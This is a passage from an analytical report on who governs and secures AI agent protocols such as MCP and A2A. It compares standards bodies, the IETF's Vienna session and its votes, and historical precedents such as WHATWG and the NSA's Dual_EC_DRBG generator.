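| MCP without a login scheme | 2024 | March 2025 | 40.55% of 7,973 live servers open in a 2026 study |
| MCP tokens without an audience | April 2025 | June 2025 | Official TypeScript library still had a fault here in October 2026 |
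| MCP session takeover | By early 2026 | July 2026 | Four official libraries on release day; the old version remains the default in one |

The measures in the table differ too much for a ranking, and an open MCP server may be harmless. But the table shows that specifying a fix early didn't ensure that it was deployed quickly. The replacement for SSL 3 was fifteen years old when POODLE appeared, and browsers protected most people by dropping SSL 3. MCP has specified fixes in months, while the IETF often took years for the older protocols, but some MCP servers and libraries still lag well behind the specification.

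Fixes spread quickly when a few companies could make the change for nearly everyone. Four companies controlled most browsers, could update them automatically, and could measure how many connections a change would break. Large OAuth providers could switch off a faulty exchange on their own servers within a day. Defences against OAuth mix-up attacks spread slowly because thousands of applications and login services each had to change, and none could force the others to.

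MCP has some of these advantages on the client side, where a few companies can update the most popular assistants centrally. Its servers and login services are much more scattered, and local servers run on people's own computers, often at whatever version the owner first installed. A2A has even fewer of these advantages, since an agent that calls others may also receive calls, and most users don't reach the network through a small group of products.

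No assistant maker has announced a date for refusing the old MCP versions. A maker that did so alone would lose connectors that its rivals kept, the same problem that held back individual browser makers. A joint date would solve this, but the browser makers chose theirs after seeing that about 1% of connections or fewer still used the versions they planned to drop. MCP's maintainers acknowledge in the Model Context Protocol lifecycle policy that the project has no shared usage data, so for now they rely on what library maintainers tell them.

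## Who should govern agent protocols?

MCP's maintainers can announce that they will remove a feature in twelve months, but only the companies that make AI assistants can stop those assistants from using it. Several standards bodies also want a say in what the protocols require.

### Who decides today

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source projects, hosts both MCP and A2A. Google handed over A2A in June 2025, two months after announcing it. Anthropic handed over MCP in December 2025, when it co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation inside the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The other top-paying members at launch were Amazon's cloud division, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft.

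Members pay fees for a voice on a governing board, which sets the budget, recruits members and approves new projects but doesn't decide what MCP requires. When MCP moved, its maintainers announced that the project would keep control of its technical direction. The Core Maintainers still accept or reject proposals, and the Lead Maintainers can veto their decisions. MCP's two creators at Anthropic were the first Lead Maintainers. MCP's governance rules give these posts to individuals, so a company can't buy one, and maintainers who change jobs keep theirs.

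Companies hold the votes in A2A. Its steering committee has eight seats, one each for Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. IBM got its seat in 2025, when it merged a rival protocol into A2A.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the Linux Foundation | December 2025 | June 2025 |
| Technical decisions | Core Maintainers, subject to a veto by the Lead Maintainers | Steering committee |
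| Seats belong to | Individuals | Eight companies |

Neither MCP's governance nor A2A's is independent of vendors. A company that pays several MCP maintainers to work on the protocol has more influence than its membership fee alone would give it. A2A is more open about whose interests it represents, but a bank that runs thousands of agents has no vote there. Anyone can submit a proposal to either project.

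### Other bodies with a claim

The IETF has the oldest claim, because both protocols depend on its TLS and OAuth standards. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), six other organisations and various industry groups that are working on AI standards.

The W3C sets standards for the web, including the decentralised identifiers that some agent designs use. Most of its newer agent work takes place in community groups, which anyone can join and which don't speak for the W3C. One of them, the AI Agent Protocol Community Group, aims to let agents discover, identify and work with one another across the web. According to the W3C archive, its mailing list carried 11 messages in September 2026 and 132 in October, though message counts measure interest rather than results. W3C members have also started a group on agent credentials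 that companies could check without a prior agreement.

In at least one case, software is being released ahead of the W3C's standards process. In February 2026 Google's Chrome team released an early preview of WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools to an agent through the browser. The specification is a community group's draft and isn't on the W3C's standards track. A W3C community group document urges people to comment "before implementation momentum makes the current design effectively permanent".

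The OpenID Foundation, which wrote the FAPI banking profile, certifies products that pass its tests. It published a white paper on identity for AI agents in October 2025 and has a group working on the subject. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, belongs to OASIS, a consortium that publishes technical standards. In January 2026, CoSAI published a guide to MCP's security threats. Developers can use it as a checklist, but it doesn't change MCP itself.

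The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public in early 2026 how to secure AI agents, published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, and launched an initiative on agent standards. These were questions and plans, and NIST presented its role as supporting industry-led standards.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, began working on agent standards in April. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that it set up one group on how agents authenticate users and another on payments. Google donated its Agent Payments Protocol to the alliance, so it now has one agent protocol at the Linux Foundation and another at FIDO.

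In a preview of its July meetings, the IETF wrote of "a rush of competing, overlapping protocols", while *The Agent Interoperability Landscape* describes 2025 as a year of rapid consolidation, with the Linux Foundation as the dominant neutral steward. Both are partly right, since IBM's protocol merged into A2A but new groups and proposals kept appearing, including at the IETF.

### The Vienna meeting

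The IETF took time to decide what to standardise. In January, Raggett (2026) quoted a draft charter under which a working group was expected to use protocols such as A2A as the baseline for its own. In March, the IETF held a session to survey the field. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) describes the session as a coordinating effort that was not meant to form a group.

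The IETF session in Vienna on 23 July 2026 was meant to form a working group. Krishnan (2026) expected 200 people in the session request, *Agent Communication Protocols*, and the IETF attendance list has 368. By then MCP and A2A were no longer the baseline. The IETF's slide deck, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), put both in an application layer above the group's own work. The chairs said the group could coordinate with the two projects but not direct them.

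The draft charter had three deliverables:

1. a set of documents on use cases, gaps in existing protocols, and requirements;
2. a protocol for creating and maintaining long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools;
3. a framework showing how this protocol would fit with existing standards for identity, authorization and transport.

The presenters argued for a session protocol using the example of a business trip. A user tells an agent to "cancel the hotel, keep the flight" while several companies' agents are working and exchanging large files. The cancellation has to reach the right agents ahead of those files. They said that HTTP, the web's basic protocol, doesn't carry information over from one request to the next, and that newer ways of sending media have no built-in concept of an agent.

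Many people in the room doubted that sessions were the answer. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next version of MCP would remove sessions, which it did five days later. But Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the proponents, took MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that developers needed a better kind. According to the IETF minutes, Richard Barnes suggested that the problem belonged to applications and asked for an example of such a session layer in a simpler setting. Mark Nottingham asked why the programs at either end shouldn't manage the context themselves.

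Ted Hardie proposed that the group design a signalling protocol for passing context, meaning what an agent needs to know about a task, from one party to the next across company boundaries. This would make it easier for people from MCP and A2A to see that the IETF didn't want to replace their protocols. Brian Trammell wanted to go further and find the smallest set of features that agents need and ordinary programs lack.

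The discussion of security was mainly about scope. The charter excluded "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model's errors, but allowed work on limiting the damage through user confirmation. Altanai Bisht objected to the exclusion and wanted the protocol to carry audit signals to help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls.

The chairs then asked for a show of hands on eight questions:

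| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
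| Will you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

About three-quarters of those who answered yes or no wanted a group, but a similar share rejected its proposed scope. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete", so some of the 124 may have wanted a larger scope and others a smaller one. The strong vote for the IETF as the venue is not very surprising, because people who attend IETF meetings tend to favour the IETF. The last row should worry the proponents most, since more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to build anything.

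None of this bound anyone. The minutes are a draft, which co-chair Orie Steele compiled with an AI model from notes, chat and slides, and they leave consensus to be confirmed on a mailing list. A working group exists only once the IETF's steering group has approved its charter, after a period of public comment. The IETF's *WG Review* (2026) notice for another proposed group, for example, includes a draft charter, a deadline for comments and a statement that the steering group had not yet decided anything. Some reports wrote as if the working group already existed. Forkast, for example, wrote that "the working group" faced "a period of intense revision".

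Charles Eckel, the IETF director responsible for the session, promised a new mailing list and invited changes to the charter; someone from the MCP project had already proposed a change. Later in July, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page listed 12 related drafts. Suresh Krishnan had asked for a round of comments before the next full meeting, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. It isn't clear whether the steering group has approved a charter since.

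### Working code and open review

Supporters of the present arrangement argue that agent software changes too quickly for a standards body. In Vienna, Grace Rachmany suggested that what the proponents called fragmentation might be the early phase of an experiment, and asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. The IETF has spent more than six years on OAuth 2.1. The Model Context Protocol project's Agents working group, whose charter was published in August 2026, has to test proposals with prototypes and feedback from implementers before it advances them.

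Agent specifications have arrived before demand in the past. In the 1990s and 2000s, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents wrote standards for software agents. According to a W3C community group report, a network based on them grew from 41 platforms in 2002 to 160 by 2005 and then declined. The standards were public and people had built working systems with them, but no lasting market developed.

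Cullen Jennings's case for the IETF is that the first working version of a protocol tends to stay, so rigour has to come early. The impersonation flaw that researchers caught in a draft of TLS 1.3 supports his argument. Despite its quick releases, MCP took sixteen months to get the issuer check.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. TLS 1.3 had both running code and open review, and running the code exposed failures that the review could not have predicted. MCP's maintainers already freeze its text for ten weeks before a release. They could use that time to have outsiders analyse any change to authorization, with automated tools like the one Lotfi and colleagues ran on A2A.

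### Implementers and independence

Santosh Pallagatti asked the Vienna meeting what would motivate the MCP and A2A communities to rebuild on a new IETF protocol when both already handled sessions and context at scale. Parisa Foroughi added that A2A already had an identifier for agents that share an objective. Both points are arguments for leaving control with the people who write and run the software, because they know what breaks and can refuse to implement a standard they dislike.

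Browser makers took over the standard for HTML, the language of web pages, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). In 2004 Mozilla and Opera asked the W3C to extend HTML so that pages could work more like applications. Participants at a W3C workshop rejected the idea because the consortium was working on a stricter successor that wasn't compatible with existing pages. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera had formed the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) and started the work themselves. The W3C returned to HTML in 2007 and later abandoned the stricter successor. For some years the two bodies published diverging versions. In 2019 the W3C agreed that the WHATWG would maintain the standard.

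This precedent suggests that implementers are best placed to make a standard succeed, but also that they may end up controlling it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla now make up the WHATWG's steering group. The precedent matters for the IETF's plans because the presenters in Vienna worked for Alibaba, China Mobile, Cisco, Huawei and Nokia, which mostly build or run networks. None worked for Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, which make the most widely used assistants. Without some of those four, the IETF could publish a good standard that few assistants support. Trammell's suggestion that the IETF define what A2A's existing identifier means, instead of inventing another, would avoid this problem.

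The case for independent governance is that a vendor writes rules that suit its own products. According to the IETF post from January, a standards organisation brings together many people's views, and its work usually reaches further than a single vendor's. MCP gives some cause for concern. When OX Security criticised the way it starts local servers, Anthropic, whose engineers created the protocol, rejected the criticism. An independent body might also have rejected it, but would have had no product to defend.

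### When a public body was steered

A standards body that is independent of vendors may still not be independent of others. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating the random numbers that computers need to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out which number somebody used is infeasible. In simplified form, where x means a point's first coordinate:

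```
output      = x( state · Q ), without its first 16 bits
next state  = x( state · P )

if  P = d · Q,  then  d · (state · Q)  =  state · P
```

Whoever chose the two points could know the number d that connects them. They could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiply each resulting point by d. One of the results gives the next state, and a little more output is enough to identify it. They could then predict everything the generator produced. Nobody else could do this, and nothing in the output would look wrong.

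Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this at a cryptography conference in 2007. They didn't accuse anyone, since they couldn't show that anybody knew d, and nobody has shown it publicly since. The security writer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use the generator, but NIST kept it in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken an encryption standard. NIST then advised against using the generator and removed it from the draft of its revised standard in 2014. RSA Security, whose software library had used the generator by default, told its customers to stop using it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made it the default, and RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

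An expert panel that reviewed the affair for NIST in 2014 recommended that the agency rely less on the NSA and hire more cryptographers of its own. The lesson applies to any body that depends on an interested party for expertise, including one that governs agent protocols, because the people who understand those protocols best mostly work for companies that sell agents.

Open procedure did somewhat better in a related case. An NSA employee co-wrote an IETF draft that would have added a field called Extended Random to TLS. Researchers later showed that the field would have made an attack on Dual_EC_DRBG much faster. The IETF never adopted it, so it stayed out of the standard, but RSA built it into its library anyway. This was the experimental extension that clashed with TLS 1.3 in Canon's printers a decade later.

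Outside reviewers made the flaw public within about a year of the standard's publication, but NIST took six more years to act on it.

### One venue or several

A single body could in principle close the gaps that Zheng and Zhang found where two agent protocols meet. In Vienna, Roberta Robert welcomed a dedicated place for the work, which might otherwise get lost.

But no single body has the expertise for all of it. Arnaud Taddei asked the group not to redefine identity work that others were already doing, and suggested using results from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Krishnan's request for the meeting likewise leaves any change to an existing IETF protocol to the group that owns it. Flanagan found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. Two groups within the IETF also sound alike but solve separate problems. One works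 on how publishers state their wishes about AI's use of their content, and the other on how automated visitors prove who runs them.

Dividing the work creates its own problems, as the separate corrections to OAuth's signed identity statements showed. Divided groups may also all choose the easy parts. At another session in Vienna, on how agents find one another, Eric Rescorla complained in the chat that the plan covered "the problem that is really easy" and nothing difficult, according to the IETF (2026) minutes. Work can be divided even within one organisation. The IETF's *BOF Requests* page lists two further agent proposals from May, one on tracing delegation and one on a global registry.

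A more modest arrangement would keep the standards groups separate and make someone responsible for each boundary between them. The IETF could maintain the format for delegated authority, which MCP and A2A both need, and the two projects could set the rules for using it. For now, none of these groups is responsible for the program that passes text from an MCP server to an A2A agent.

### Voluntary adoption and regulation

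All these bodies publish standards that companies may ignore. Supporters of voluntary adoption, NIST among them, expect industry to lead because it has the knowledge and because laws are hard to revise. Schneier has long argued the opposite, most fully in his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*. He says buyers can't judge a product's security and the victims of a breach often aren't the buyers, so the market rewards companies that skimp on security. The many MCP servers that don't require a login partly fit this account.

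British banking combined regulation with an industry standard. In 2017 the UK's competition regulator ordered nine large banks to give other companies access to customers' accounts through a common interface, with the customer's consent. The regulator left the choice of protocol to a body set up under the order, which chose FAPI, and the OpenID Foundation provided the tests. The order secured adoption by banks that had little commercial reason to let competitors in. But when researchers published serious attacks on FAPI in 2019, a mandatory system already relied on it, so the banks needed a way to move to a corrected version.

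Regulators could therefore avoid freezing the protocols, as some fear they would, by regulating the result and leaving the text to specialists. A rule could require companies that offer agents access to payments or health records to use a current, tested authorization profile, without naming a version of MCP. It would not reach a hobbyist's open server or a developer in another country, and it would not settle who is liable when an agent does harm. Thomas Hardjono told the Vienna meeting that the American Bar Association was interested in how protocols might record an agent's owner to help determine liability.

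### Powers that security needs

Any body that governs an agent protocol needs the power to require protections, test for them, remove unsafe features and receive reports of faults. No organization fully holds all of these powers for MCP or A2A.

Any of these bodies can write MUST in a document, but it is harder to find somebody who will refuse to connect to software that ignores it. For MCP, the assistant makers and the companies that buy from them could refuse, and several of them already sit on the Agentic AI Foundation's board. The board has no say over the protocol's text, but its members could agree to enforce it in their own products, as the four browser makers did when they dropped old versions of TLS. A foundation that owns a protocol's trademark can also refuse its use to products that fail the tests, which would address Hammer's complaint that almost anything could be called OAuth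 2.0.

The OpenID Foundation is the best model for testing because it tests products and publishes which ones passed. MCP ranks code libraries in a similar way, but it doesn't rank the servers that people connect to. A governing body should also require the two-account test for missing access checks.

MCP has a timetable for removing deprecated features, but its governors also need figures on how many connections still use a feature to judge when it is safe to remove. The assistant makers are the ones who could collect those figures.

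When someone privately reports a security flaw to the IETF or MCP, the people who judge the report may have written the faulty text. MCP's governors could send disputed reports to reviewers who work for none of the companies involved, set a deadline for their answer, and publish their answer once a fix is available or they have rejected the report. Shumow and Ferguson's finding was public from 2007, but no rule required NIST to answer them.
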